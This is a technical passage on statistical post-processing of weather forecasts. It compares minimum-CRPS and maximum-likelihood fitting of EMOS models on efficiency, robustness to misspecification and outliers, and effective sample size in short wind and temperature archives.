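For n independent draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a short calculation shows how much precision a forecaster loses by fitting with the CRPS instead of maximum likelihood. It starts from the derivatives of the CRPS, which are 1 − 2Φ(z) for μ and 2φ(z) − 1/√π for σ, where z is the standardised error.

**The mean.** When the model is correct, Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so 1 − 2Φ(z) is uniform between −1 and 1. Its variance is J = 1/3. The derivative of 1 − 2Φ(z) with respect to μ is 2φ(z)/σ. Since the expected value of φ(z) is ∫φ² = 1/(2√π), the curvature is H = 1/(σ√π). The variance of the estimate is

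J/(nH²) = πσ²/(3n) ≈ 1.047 σ²/n.

Maximum likelihood estimates μ by the sample mean, with variance σ²/n. The efficiency of the CRPS is 3/π ≈ 0.955.

**The standard deviation.** The expected value of φ(z)² is ∫φ³ = 1/(2π√3). The variance of the gradient is therefore J = 4/(2π√3) − 1/π = (2/√3 − 1)/π ≈ 0.049. The derivative of the gradient with respect to σ is 2z²φ(z)/σ, and its expected value is H = 1/(2σ√π). The variance of the estimate is

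J/(nH²) = 4(2/√3 − 1)σ²/n ≈ 0.619 σ²/n.

The maximum likelihood estimate of the standard deviation has variance σ²/(2n), so the efficiency of the minimum-CRPS estimate is about 0.81. By symmetry, the off-diagonal entries of H and J are zero, so errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation are uncorrelated in large samples.

When σ = 2 m/s, the precision of the estimates depends far more on the number of independent days than on the choice of score in this example. With 1,000 days, the CRPS estimates have standard errors of 0.065 m/s for the mean and 0.050 m/s for the standard deviation, compared with 0.063 and 0.045 m/s under maximum likelihood. With 60 days, the standard errors are 0.26 and 0.20 m/s for the CRPS estimates and 0.26 and 0.18 m/s under maximum likelihood.

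A simulation by Jordan and colleagues agrees with these formulas. They fitted a normal distribution to 1,000 samples of 500 values each, once with each score. The two sets of errors had very similar distributions, and the estimates of σ varied slightly less under maximum likelihood. The formulas predict that the standard error under the CRPS is 11% larger for σ and 2% larger for μ than under maximum likelihood.

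The efficiency loss comes from how the two methods respond to distant observations. The table shows approximately how far a single observation moves each estimate, in units of σ/n.

| z | Mean, CRPS | Mean, maximum likelihood | Standard deviation, CRPS | Standard deviation, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.83 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.69 | 2 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
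| 3 | 1.77 | 3 | 1.97 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 1.77 | 4 | 2.00 | 7.50 |

If the data are normal, an observation four standard deviations out is much stronger evidence for a wide distribution than one three standard deviations out. Maximum likelihood uses that evidence, whereas under the CRPS both observations have practically the same effect. This limit on the influence of outliers can be an advantage when the assumed distribution is wrong.

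The loss also depends on the family of distributions. The same calculation gives these efficiencies:

| Distribution | Parameter | Efficiency of the CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | location | 1 |
| Logistic | scale | 0.92 |
| Normal | mean | 0.955 |
| Normal | standard deviation | 0.81 |
| Exponential | mean | 0.93 |

The logistic distribution has heavier tails, so even maximum likelihood gives outliers less weight. For the location parameter, the gradients of the log score and the CRPS are both proportional to 1 − 2F(y), so maximum likelihood and CRPS minimisation estimate it equally precisely.

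### What estimation error costs in forecast quality

Users of a forecast care less about the coefficients than about the forecasts that result from them. Near θ₀ the expected score is approximately a quadratic function, so an error θ̂ − θ₀ raises it by ½(θ̂ − θ₀)ᵀH(θ̂ − θ₀). Averaging over the possible training samples and inserting the sandwich covariance gives the expected loss

tr(JH⁻¹)/(2n),

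where tr denotes the sum of the diagonal entries. In the normal example this is

σ√π/(6n) + (2/√3 − 1)σ/(√π n) ≈ 0.295 σ/n + 0.087 σ/n = 0.383 σ/n.

A forecaster who knew μ and σ would have an expected CRPS of σ/√π ≈ 0.564σ. Estimation error raises this by a fraction of about 0.68/n, which is 1.1% for 60 days and 0.07% for 1,000. More than three quarters of the increase comes from error in estimating the mean.

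If the forecaster instead issues the n past observations as an ensemble, without fitting a distribution, the expected CRPS exceeds the ideal score by exactly 1/n of that score. Knowing that the data are normal reduces this already small excess by only a third.

Maximum likelihood does slightly better here even when the CRPS is the measure of success. Its estimates have variances of σ²/n and σ²/(2n), which lead to a loss of 0.625/n, compared with 0.68/n for minimum-CRPS fitting. Minimising the CRPS gives the best score on the training data, but noisier estimates of the true parameters. If the model is correct, there is therefore no statistical reason to prefer the CRPS for fitting. Any case for it must depend on the model being wrong, or on convenience.

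In a regression model, the loss grows with the number of coefficients. If the model is normal and the true standard deviation is the same every day, each coefficient for the mean adds π/6 ≈ 0.52 to the numerator, and each coefficient for the scale adds 2/√3 − 1 ≈ 0.15. The table shows the resulting loss for normal models of several sizes, as a percentage of the ideal CRPS.

| Coefficients for mean and scale | Loss with 60 days | Loss with 100 days | Loss with 1,000 days |
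|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 4 + 4 | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.27% |
| 6 + 6 | 6.8% | 4.1% | 0.41% |
| 21 + 2 | 19% | 11% | 1.1% |

In Scheuerer and Möller's German wind data, the best and worst of three distribution families differed by about 1% in mean CRPS. With a few months of training data, adding four coefficients can easily raise the CRPS by more than that. The last row of the table is consistent with their judgement that 23 coefficients per station are too many even for 100 days. With three years of independent days, estimation error raises the CRPS only slightly for every model in the table.

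This calculation does not depend on the correlation between predictors, because errors in the weights of near-duplicate members offset one another. Similarly, a coefficient that hardly affects the expected score, such as Scheuerer's α₂ for rainfall, can be very uncertain without making the forecasts much worse.

This insensitivity also means that a model with a good mean CRPS can still give inaccurate probabilities for rare events. In the normal example, underestimating σ by 10% raises the expected CRPS by only about 0.26%, but it can substantially change the forecast probability of a rare gale.

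Fitting also makes scores on the training data too favourable. Dawid and colleagues study how far it lowers the total training score below its value at θ₀. On average, fitting lowers the mean training score by tr(JH⁻¹)/(2n) and raises the expected score on new data by the same amount. The gap between the training score and the score on new data is therefore twice the loss in the table. For the model with 23 coefficients and 100 days, the gap is about 23%, so a comparison of training scores would strongly favour the larger model.

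All these figures are first-order approximations and become less reliable as n falls. For maximum likelihood in the two-parameter normal example, the exact expected loss in log score exceeds the approximate value 1/n by 9% for 60 cases, 19% for 30 and 75% for 10. A model with 23 coefficients and 60 days is well outside the range where the approximation is accurate. Confidence intervals have a similar problem. Giummolè, Mameli and colleagues (2019), in *Objective Bayesian inference with proper scoring rules*, note that first-order methods have proved inaccurate in several examples. Dawid and colleagues warn that the usual symmetric intervals may be less accurate in small samples.

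### A model in which the CRPS is much less efficient

Minimising the CRPS does not always give efficiencies close to 1. Yuen and Stoev developed their theory for max-stable models, which describe how the largest values at several places, such as the annual maximum wind speeds at a group of stations, depend on one another. The CRPS is attractive for these models because their likelihood is often too complicated to compute, while their distribution function is manageable.

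Both methods are feasible for one such model, the multivariate logistic. Yuen and Stoev simulated data for five sites with a scale parameter of 5 and a dependence parameter of 0.7, where 1 means independence and 0 means complete dependence. They repeated the experiment 500 times for each sample size. The table gives the standard deviations of the estimates.

| Parameter | CRPS, n = 100 | Maximum likelihood, n = 100 | CRPS, n = 1,000 | Maximum likelihood, n = 1,000 |
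|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.519 | 0.319 | 0.158 | 0.100 |
| Dependence | 0.048 | 0.028 | 0.015 | 0.008 |

Yuen and Stoev describe their estimator as about half as efficient as maximum likelihood, which matches its standard deviations, 1.6 to 1.9 times as large. Because the number of cases needed depends on the variance, the CRPS fit would need roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as many cases for the same precision. The sandwich formula worked well, and its nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in 93% to 95% of the repetitions, even with 100 cases.

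A second experiment, using a spatial model with 30 sites, compared CRPS estimation with a composite likelihood, which combines the likelihoods of pairs of sites. With 100 cases, the CRPS estimates of a range parameter whose true value was 100 had a standard deviation of 114, against 15 for the composite likelihood. The CRPS estimates of a smoothness parameter whose true value was 1 averaged 1.25. Yuen and Stoev call the estimates essentially unbiased, but that is hard to reconcile with a mean 25% too high over 100 repetitions.

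These results do not apply directly to a wind forecast for one station. Yuen and Stoev's score is a multivariate CRPS that compares distribution functions along 1,000 random directions. They chose the weight to simplify the formulas and suspect that a better one would improve the precision. The parameters also describe dependence between places, which a single-station EMOS model does not include. Still, the experiments show that the efficiency of a CRPS fit can range from excellent to very poor, depending on the model and the weighting.

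### Regression on a changing ensemble

The observations in an EMOS archive come from different distributions, because the ensemble gives every day its own mean and spread. The expected value of a proper score, averaged over all values of the predictors, is still lowest when the forecast equals the true conditional distribution for practically every value, according to a theorem that Waghmare and Ziegel review.

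The result of Bücher and colleagues covers samples of this kind. They treat the predictors as fixed numbers and let each observation have its own distribution. For the CRPS they assume that:

- the observations are independent
- the predictor values settle into a stable long-run distribution
- the link functions are continuous
- the coefficients are identifiable and lie in a closed, bounded set
- a moment slightly higher than the second is bounded over all permitted distributions.

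The estimates then converge to the true coefficients with probability one. This holds even if the minimisation is inexact, as long as the fitted coefficients score at least as well on the training data as the true ones, up to a difference that vanishes as n grows. A search that stops early may meet this condition, but one that gets stuck in a poor local minimum does not.

The sandwich formula, with H and J averaged over the training days, estimates the error at a particular n, which consistency alone cannot do. In a normal model with constant σ, the standard error of the weight b of the ensemble mean is √(π/3) σ/(v√n), where v is the day-to-day standard deviation of the ensemble mean. With σ = 2 m/s and v = 4 m/s, it is 0.07 for 60 days and 0.016 for 1,000, both small compared with b, which is usually near 1.

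The effect of the ensemble spread S is much harder to estimate. In the link ln σ = b₀ + b₁ ln S, b₁ is 0 if the spread is useless and 1 if the uncertainty is proportional to it. If ln S varies with a standard deviation of 0.3 and the true b₁ is zero, the standard error of b₁ is 0.787/(0.3√n). This is 0.34 for 60 independent days, so chance alone could easily produce an estimate of 0.5. With 1,000 days, it falls to 0.08. Maximum likelihood would reduce these standard errors by only a tenth. A short archive at one station can therefore be enough to correct the average spread quite well, but not to show whether the forecast distribution should widen when the ensemble does.

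### Convergence rates and error bounds

An EMOS model assumes a family of distributions and a few link functions. Methods that assume less learn more slowly. The analogue method, for example, uses as its forecast the observations from the r past days whose forecasts were most similar to today's. Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional regression and its evaluation with the CRPS*, bound the expected loss of this nearest-neighbour method by the sum of two terms. The first is proportional to 1/r and arises because the forecast contains only r observations. The second grows with r/n, where n is the number of past days available, because using more neighbours brings in less similar days.

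For two or more predictors, the best compromise gives a loss of order n^(−2h/(2h+d)), where d is the number of predictors and h, at most 1, measures how smoothly the true distribution changes with them. Pic and colleagues also prove that this rate is minimax optimal, meaning that no method has a better worst-case rate within the class of distributions they consider. A kernel method, which uses all past days whose forecasts are within a certain distance of today's, reaches the rate for any number of predictors.

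In the smoothest case considered, h = 1, halving the loss takes about 4 times as much data with two predictors and 11 times as much with five. A correct parametric model, whose loss is proportional to 1/n, needs twice as much. This difference is the main statistical argument for simple EMOS models when the archive is short.

Some assumptions about shape recover part of the difference. *Risk Bounds For Distributional Regression* (2025) treats the case where the probability of staying below any threshold changes in only one direction along the sample. The bound is then of order n^(−2/3) in general, and improves to 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor, if the distribution changes in only a few steps.

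Rates describe how the loss falls with n, but not how large it is for a given archive. Dombry and Zaoui (2024), in *Distributional regression*, provide bounds with explicit constants for models that minimise the CRPS, and they show that EMOS qualifies if its predictors and coefficients are bounded and the observations have light tails. Their bound concerns the estimation error, which is the expected CRPS of the fitted model minus that of the best model in the same family. The family need not contain the truth. For K coefficients and n independent cases, the estimation error is with probability 1 − δ at most

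√( c ln(2n^K/δ)/n ), with c = 64(β₁² + β₂²),

provided that n is large enough for the size of the parameter set. The constants β₁ and β₂ limit the tails of the observations and of the forecasts' mean absolute values, and β₁ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the observations.

For an ordinary wind archive, this bound is too loose to be useful. With four coefficients, 1,000 days, δ = 0.05 and both constants at 2 m/s, the bound is 4.0 m/s. By comparison, a perfect normal forecast with σ = 2 m/s has an expected CRPS of 1.13 m/s, and the first-order formula gives an average loss of about 0.0015 m/s for a correct four-coefficient model. Reducing the bound to 0.1 m/s would take more than three million cases. The bound is loose partly because it has to hold for every distribution that meets the assumptions, including cases in which the model is wrong. It also falls only about as fast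 as 1/√n, while the loss of a well-behaved parametric model falls as 1/n.

For data with heavier tails, such as rainfall, Dombry and Zaoui assume a finite moment of order p instead of light tails. The bound then shrinks at the rate n^(−p/(2(p+K))), where K is the number of coefficients. With p = 4 and four coefficients, the rate is n^(−1/4), so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. They suggest that more refined mathematical tools could strengthen their results.

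The same paper also covers choosing between fitted models on separate validation data. With M candidates and N validation cases, the chosen model is worse than the best candidate by at most 4√((β₁² + β₂²) ln(2M/δ)/N), with probability 1 − δ, where β₂ now limits the forecasts of the fitted candidates. The bound grows slowly as candidates are added, because M enters only through its logarithm. For three candidates, one year of independent days and the same constants as before, the bound is 1.3 m/s, far larger than the 0.007 m/s difference between the three wind families that Scheuerer and Möller compared.

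## What happens when the assumed distribution is wrong

The standard errors and efficiencies in the previous section hold if the weather follows the assumed distribution for some choice of coefficients. Real forecast errors never follow it exactly. Their tails may be heavier than a normal distribution's, or their spread may depend on something the model leaves out. When the model is misspecified in this way, it has no true coefficients, and the choice of score affects the forecasts no matter how long the archive is.

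### Each score has its own best approximation

As the archive grows, the mean score approaches its expected value, and the fit approaches the coefficients with the lowest expected score. Let G be the true distribution function with density g, and F the model's with density f. For the CRPS, the best coefficients minimise

∫ (F(t) − G(t))² dt,

and for the log score they minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence

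∫ g(t) ln( g(t)/f(t) ) dt.

Both integrals have a minimum of zero if F can equal G. If it cannot, their minima are usually at different coefficients. Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, point out that the sandwich formula still describes the sampling error, but around each score's own limit. H = J no longer holds for the log score, so the standard errors that most maximum likelihood software prints are invalid.

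Suppose the forecast errors follow a logistic distribution with scale 1, which has somewhat heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the forecaster fits a normal one. Both scores give the right mean. Maximum likelihood matches the variance, so σ approaches the true standard deviation, π/√3 ≈ 1.81. Minimum CRPS estimation sets the average of 2φ(z) − 1/√π to zero, which gives σ ≈ 1.70. The likelihood forecasts are about 7% wider, and more data will not remove the difference. The table gives the share of observations inside each fit's central prediction intervals.

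| Nominal coverage | Maximum likelihood | Minimum CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 51.8% |
| 66.7% | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 88.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 97.5% |

The CRPS fit has coverage closer to the nominal value for the two narrower intervals, and the likelihood fit is closer for the two wider ones, so which fit is better calibrated depends on the part of the distribution that matters to the user. For the 99% interval, 1% of observations should fall outside, but 1.9% do under maximum likelihood and 2.5% under minimum CRPS.

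### How strongly one observation can pull the fit

For a normal forecast, the CRPS grows only linearly in the standardised error z, so its derivatives with respect to μ and σ are bounded, whereas those of the log score, −z/σ and (1 − z²)/σ, are unbounded.

The influence function measures how much a small amount of contamination at a point y changes an estimate. Dawid and colleagues show that for a minimum-score estimate, this function is the inverse of H times the gradient of the score at y. If the gradient is bounded in y, so is the influence function, and the estimate is called B-robust. For a normal distribution, minimum CRPS estimates are B-robust but maximum likelihood estimates are not. According to *Robust inference for nonlinear regression models from the Tsallis score* (2020), maximum likelihood estimates are not B-robust in general.

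Maximum likelihood and minimum CRPS differ greatly in how they respond to gross errors. Suppose the forecast mean is 10 m/s and σ is 2 m/s on each of 1,000 days, and a faulty instrument records 50 m/s on one of them. Maximum likelihood raises σ to about 2.37 m/s, which makes every forecast 18% wider, while minimum CRPS raises it by about 0.004 m/s. Minimum CRPS also limits the influence of a real storm, which is a drawback if the forecasts are meant for storms.

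In an EMOS model, the derivative of the CRPS with respect to the weight b of the ensemble mean X̄ is (1 − 2Φ(z))X̄. This derivative is bounded in the observation but not in X̄, so a corrupt forecast in the archive can still badly distort the fit.

The advantage over maximum likelihood also depends on the family of distributions. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, note that for a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, the log score grows only linearly, as the CRPS does. For a Student's t distribution of fixed shape, the gradient of the log score is bounded with respect to both location and scale. A heavy-tailed distribution can therefore make maximum likelihood robust too, because it gives distant observations a low but not negligible probability.

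Bolin and Wallin use a stricter definition of robustness, which the CRPS does not meet: both the score and its gradient must stay bounded as the observation moves away from the forecast. They propose a robust CRPS that caps the distance |x − y| at a constant c, and they prove that it is proper.

### Too wide or too narrow

Outliers are only part of the explanation, because the two scores also penalise a wrong spread differently. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani, 2025) compares forecasts that have the right shape but a scale too large or too small by the same factor k. Under the CRPS, the forecast that is too wide always has the worse expected score.

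The expected CRPS exceeds its minimum by the integral of (F − G)², where F and G are the forecast and true cumulative distribution functions. Swapping F and G leaves this integral unchanged, and stretching both distributions by a factor k multiplies it by k. A forecast that is k times too wide therefore raises the expected CRPS exactly k times as much as one that is k times too narrow. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, doubling the forecast's σ raises the expected CRPS by 0.092, and halving it raises the score by 0.046. The log score penalises the narrow forecast more, rising by 0.32 when σ is doubled and by 0.81 when it is halved.

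For the log score, the direction is the same for normal, exponential, Laplace, Weibull and gamma scale families, but it reverses for the inverse gamma and disappears for the Cauchy. The theorems also assume that forecast and truth belong to the same family, which is not the case in a misspecified fit. Data on summer maximum temperatures from 30 climate models suggest that the pattern holds more generally. Where a model's distribution was too wide, Buchweitz and colleagues replaced it with one that was too narrow by the same factor, and the average excess CRPS fell for all 30 models. Where it was too narrow, the reverse change lowered the average excess log score for all 30.

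The CRPS can still favour a wider forecast when the scale of the errors may change, so these results don't justify issuing narrow forecasts as a precaution. Buchweitz and colleagues also consider a forecaster who knows the training distribution perfectly but expects the scale to change, as it may after a model upgrade. If the errors are normal and their standard deviation is equally likely to double or to halve, the best normal forecast under the CRPS is 15% wider than the training distribution. Under the log score, it is 46% wider.

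### Temperature forecasts fitted both ways

A comparison by Gneiting and colleagues made minimum CRPS estimation popular in meteorology. They fitted their normal EMOS model for the Pacific Northwest by both minimum CRPS and maximum likelihood. The intervals in the table should contain 66.7% of the observations.

| Quantity and fit | Coverage | Mean width | Mean CRPS | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
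| Pressure, maximum likelihood | 68.1% | 4.92 | 1.394 | 2.327 |
| Pressure, minimum CRPS | 65.9% | 4.71 | 1.393 | 2.326 |
| Temperature, maximum likelihood | 72.7% | 5.92 | 1.615 | 2.490 |
| Temperature, minimum CRPS | 68.6% | 5.43 | 1.606 | 2.487 |

For temperature, fitting by maximum likelihood instead of minimum CRPS made the intervals 9% wider and the coverage six percentage points too high, but the mean CRPS differed by only 0.6%. The coverages resemble the 70.5% and 67.6% in the logistic example, so moderately heavy tails could produce such a gap. For pressure, the two fits differed little. Gneiting and colleagues concluded, as a rule of thumb, that maximum likelihood fits tend to be too wide.

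The CRPS fit also had the better log score, although in large samples the likelihood fit should do better on that score if the test days resemble the training days. The difference was only 0.003 over 39 test days and may well be due to chance or the changing season. The experiment used only the normal distribution, so it could not show whether the likelihood fit scored worse because of the likelihood or because of the distribution.

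In *Estimation Methods for Nonhomogeneous Regression Models*, Gebetsberger, Messner and colleagues (2018) fitted normal, logistic and Student's t distributions with both scores. The Student's t has an additional parameter ν, the degrees of freedom, and its tails become heavier as ν falls. The data were temperature records from 2011 to 2016 at 11 places in Austria, Italy, Switzerland and Germany, together with forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble at lead times from 6 to 96 hours. Each combination of place and lead time had its own regression, giving 311 regressions and 581,076 pairs of forecast and observation, or nearly 1,900 pairs per regression. The location depended on the ensemble mean and the time of year, and the logarithm of the scale depended on the logarithm of the ensemble's standard deviation.

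For testing, they split each record at random into ten parts and forecast each part with a model trained on the other nine. Neighbouring days can therefore appear in both the training and test data, which probably makes all the models' scores look slightly better than they should but should hardly affect the comparison between them.

When normal distributions were fitted at a site in the Alps, the 90% intervals for some lead times contained too many observations under maximum likelihood and too few under minimum CRPS, as in the logistic example. The PIT histogram for 24-hour forecasts had a hump in the middle under maximum likelihood. Under minimum CRPS the hump was lower, but peaks at both ends gave the histogram a W shape. The W appears because a normal distribution with a compromise value of σ is too wide for the many small errors and too narrow for the few large ones.

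With a Student's t distribution, both histograms became almost flat and nearly identical. The estimated tails were heaviest at night and close to normal in the afternoon, so even at a single station the normal distribution suits only some lead times.

The next table gives the share of all 311 fits in which a heavy-tailed distribution scored better than the normal distribution fitted by the same method.

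| Distribution and fit | Better mean CRPS | Better mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, minimum CRPS | 59% | 84% |
| Logistic, maximum likelihood | 76% | 82% |
| Student's t, minimum CRPS | 80% | 93% |
| Student's t, maximum likelihood | 86% | 97% |

The CRPS is less sensitive than the log score to the choice of distribution, and it is least sensitive when the model was also fitted by minimising the CRPS. A forecaster who uses only the CRPS for both fitting and evaluation could easily conclude that the normal distribution is good enough.

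Student's t performed best on average, but the logistic, which has one parameter fewer, achieved most of the same improvement over the normal distribution. Half of the likelihood fits of the Student's t had degrees of freedom ν below about 9, and three quarters had ν below about 14. However, in 18-hour forecasts for all stations together, the tails of the Student's t were too heavy, while the logistic was almost perfectly calibrated. Gebetsberger and colleagues suspect that a single ν for the whole year is too simple.

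### A simulation with a known truth

The correct coefficients are unknown for real data, so Gebetsberger and colleagues simulated 5,000 ensemble forecasts with the bias and underdispersion of the Alpine site, and drew the observations from logistic distributions with known parameters. They repeated this 1,000 times and fitted normal and logistic models with both scores.

The normal models recovered the coefficients for the location, and also the slope that links the scale to the ensemble spread. Only the intercept of the scale, whose true value was 0.9, separated the two methods: both estimates were too high, and maximum likelihood gave the higher one. Part of this is only a matter of units, because the σ of a normal distribution is its standard deviation, while that of a logistic distribution with scale s is 1.81s. On the logarithmic scale the factor adds 0.60, so maximum likelihood should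 settle near 1.50. The limit of 1.70 found above puts minimum CRPS near 1.43. (Gebetsberger and colleagues multiply 0.9 by 1.8 instead and arrive at 1.62, but the intercept is a logarithm.)

With logistic models, both methods recovered all four coefficients, and maximum likelihood estimated them slightly more precisely, as theory predicts for a correct model. When the sample grew from 5,000 to 50,000 cases, the small differences between the PIT histograms of the two logistic fits vanished, while the W shape in the histograms of the normal models became sharper.

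When the observations came from normal distributions and the models were logistic, the models' tails were too heavy and the histograms were M-shaped. The two fits again differed most in the tails. A forecaster can therefore use the histogram's shape to judge whether the distribution needs heavier or lighter tails, at least for symmetric errors. The simulations did not cover wind speed or rainfall, which are skewed.

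### A robust choice or a warning sign

Gebetsberger and colleagues have interpreted these results in two ways. In *Minimum CRPS vs. maximum likelihood* (2018), a short summary of the study, they call the minimum CRPS fit "somewhat more robust" when the assumed tails are too light. In the article itself, they decline to recommend one method over the other. They treat a difference between the fits as evidence that the assumed distribution is wrong, and advise changing it.

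The case for robustness is good in the centre of the distribution. There the CRPS fit usually has more accurate coverage, and a few bad observations cannot spoil it. The price appears further out. Martin and colleagues simulated financial returns with very heavy tails (Student's t with ν = 3) and fitted a normal model with changing variance. They started with 1,000 values and scored the forecasts on 5,000 later ones. Written as penalties, the results were these:

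| Evaluation score | Fitted by maximum likelihood | Fitted by minimum CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 1.248 | 1.233 |
| Log score | 2.335 | 2.452 |
| Log score focused on the highest tenth of outcomes | 0.574 | 0.654 |

Minimum CRPS fitting improved the CRPS by 1.2% but worsened the upper-tail score by 14%. With ν = 30, which is close to normal, the two fits had the same CRPS to three decimals and almost the same log score. Few weather errors have tails as heavy as those in the first experiment, but minimum CRPS fitting should still improve the CRPS and worsen the upper-tail score whenever the assumed tails are too light.

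A gap between the fits is a useful warning only if it is larger than chance would produce. If the normal model is correct, the variance of the difference between the two estimates of σ is the difference of their variances, because maximum likelihood is efficient. The values in the previous section give a variance of (0.619 − 0.5)σ²/n, so the standard error of the gap is 0.345σ/√n. With 1,000 independent days, the standard error is 1.1% of σ, and chance would be very unlikely to produce the 7% gap that logistic errors cause. The standard error rises to 4.5% with 60 days, so the same gap could easily be due to chance.

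For an archive of about three years, comparing the two fits can reveal more than looking at a histogram, and fitting the model twice takes very little computation. With 1,000 PIT values divided into 20 bins, as in the study by Gebetsberger and colleagues, a calibrated forecast puts 50 in each bin, give or take 7. The normal model fitted to logistic errors by minimum CRPS would put about 58 in each of the outermost bins, which is barely noticeable.

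A gap can come from a missing predictor of the spread as well as from heavy tails. Suppose that the errors are normal every day, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s on half of the days and 2 m/s on the other half, but the model gives every day the same spread. The errors taken together then have a kurtosis of 4.1, close to the 4.2 of a logistic distribution and well above the 3 of a normal one. Switching to a logistic distribution would improve the average calibration, but the forecasts would still be too wide on the days with small errors and too narrow on the others. Better predictors for the scale are therefore worth trying before a heavier-tailed distribution, as long as the archive is long enough to estimate the extra coefficients.

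The two readings are compatible. With a few weeks of data, a forecaster can hardly test the tails, and minimum CRPS is a sensible precaution that loses little efficiency. With a few years of data, a clear gap is a reason to look for a better model, and once the model fits, the choice of score matters little. The evidence does not support relying on minimum CRPS to repair a distribution with the wrong tails, since the resulting forecasts of rare events can be worse than those from maximum likelihood.

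### Days with a large spread count for more

The CRPS also gives more weight to cases with a wide distribution, which matters when a model is imperfect. Bolin and Wallin show that if the mean is wrong by a small fraction of σ, or σ by a small percentage, the expected CRPS rises in proportion to σ. The same relative error therefore adds ten times as much to the expected CRPS when the standard deviation is 1 as when it is 0.1. The log score penalises both errors equally, a property they call local scale invariance.

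An archive that pools stations or seasons mixes cases with different forecast uncertainty. If one set of coefficients cannot suit both a sheltered valley and an exposed summit, minimising the CRPS will give coefficients closer to those that suit the place with the larger uncertainty. The result can also depend on rather few cases. In Bolin and Wallin's regression for pedestrian counts on 227 street segments in Stockholm, leaving out the 20 or so busiest segments halved the mean CRPS.

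Bolin and Wallin leave the consequences for parameter estimation to later research, but the sandwich formula gives the answer in a simple case. Suppose the model is correct except for one unknown factor that multiplies the spread σ of every forecast, and let v be the standard deviation of σ across cases divided by its mean. Unequal spreads then multiply the variance of the minimum CRPS estimate of the factor by 1 + v² but do not change the variance of the likelihood estimate. For v = 0.5, the CRPS fit needs 25% more data to be as precise as it would be with equal spreads.

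Their remedy is the scaled CRPS. Written as a penalty, it is

SCRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| / E|X − X'| + ½ ln E|X − X'|,

where X and X' are again independent draws from F. The first term measures the error relative to the spread of the forecast, and the second keeps the forecaster from lowering the first by issuing very wide forecasts. For a normal distribution this becomes

SCRPS = √π [ φ(z) + ½z(2Φ(z) − 1) ] + ½ ln(2σ/√π).

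The score is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean and is locally scale invariant. It uses the same two expectations as the CRPS, so it is just as easy to compute from an ensemble. In simulated series of 600 values with strongly varying volatility, it ranked the correct model above slightly wrong ones about as often as the log score did, and considerably more often than the CRPS did. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea to extremes, such as heavy rainfall at places with different climates.

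Fitting with the scaled CRPS would give up some of the CRPS's robustness. For a normal forecast, the derivative of the scaled CRPS with respect to ln σ is ½ − (√π/2) z(2Φ(z) − 1), which falls without limit as the error grows, though linearly rather than quadratically as with the log score. In the example with logistic errors, the scaled CRPS gives σ ≈ 1.75, between 1.70 for the CRPS and 1.81 for maximum likelihood. The scaled CRPS also has no finite value when all ensemble members agree, so it cannot be used to compare probabilistic forecasts with single-valued ones.

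Users do not always want every case to have equal weight. In Bolin and Wallin's example of disease counts, scale invariance would remove the extra weight that large populations should have. The weighting of the CRPS may also suit forecasts of damaging winds if the windiest days are the most uncertain. But the weight depends on the width of the forecast, not the strength of the wind, so an uncertain day with moderate wind counts for more than a well-predicted gale.

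## How much information a few years contain

A station with one forecast a day provides 1,095 cases in three years for each lead time, or about 270 if only December to February counts. Forecast errors persist from day to day, so three years contain fewer independent cases than days, and for some purposes only three, one per year. The error estimates in the earlier sections, however, treat every day as an independent draw.

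### From days to independent cases

A forecast that misjudges a high-pressure system is often wrong in the same direction for several days. Suppose that errors on successive days have correlation ρ, and that the correlation is ρ² for errors two days apart, ρ³ for three, and so on. The average of n such errors is then about as precise as the average of

n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent ones. For ρ = 0.3, this effective sample size is 590 for three years and 145 for three winters. For ρ = 0.5, it is 365 and 90. The correlation that matters is that of the forecast errors, which is usually much lower than that of the weather itself.

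Persistence affects some coefficients more than others. With persistence, J in the sandwich formula must include the covariances between the score gradients of different days. If the errors are normal, the gradient with respect to the spread has a correlation of at most ρ² from one day to the next, because it depends on the error's size, not its sign. With ρ = 0.3, three years are therefore worth more than 900 independent days for estimating the average spread, but only 590 for estimating the bias.

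Other lead times and model runs from the same days add little independent information. Primo, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Model Output Statistics and Neural Networks to Postprocess Wind Gusts*, trained neural networks on forecasts for 170 German stations. Training one network on all 19 lead times and both daily runs raised the number of training cases from about 83,000 to 3.1 million but improved the forecasts only slightly. The smaller set may already have been large enough, and the 38 forecasts for each station and day shared much of their error.

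Some errors last for a whole season. A winter of frequent westerly storms may suit the weather model better than a winter of calm, cold spells. Suppose that the average wind speed error varies between winters with a standard deviation τ of 0.3 m/s, while daily errors have a standard deviation of 2 m/s and ρ = 0.3. The variance of the bias estimated from three winters is then

0.3²/3 + 2²/145 = 0.030 + 0.028 = 0.058,

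which gives a standard error of 0.24 m/s. With 270 independent days, it would be 0.12 m/s. In this example, three winters are worth only about 70 independent days. Observations from neighbouring stations could reduce the second term, but hardly the first, because those stations experienced the same three winters.

### Testing on whole years

Persistence also makes some tests of a fitted model too favourable. Cross-validation tests a model on each part of the archive in turn, after fitting it to the rest. When days are assigned at random to ten parts, as in the study by Gebetsberger and colleagues, 99% of the test days have at least one adjacent day in the training data. A flexible model can then score well by reproducing the errors of the day before or after.

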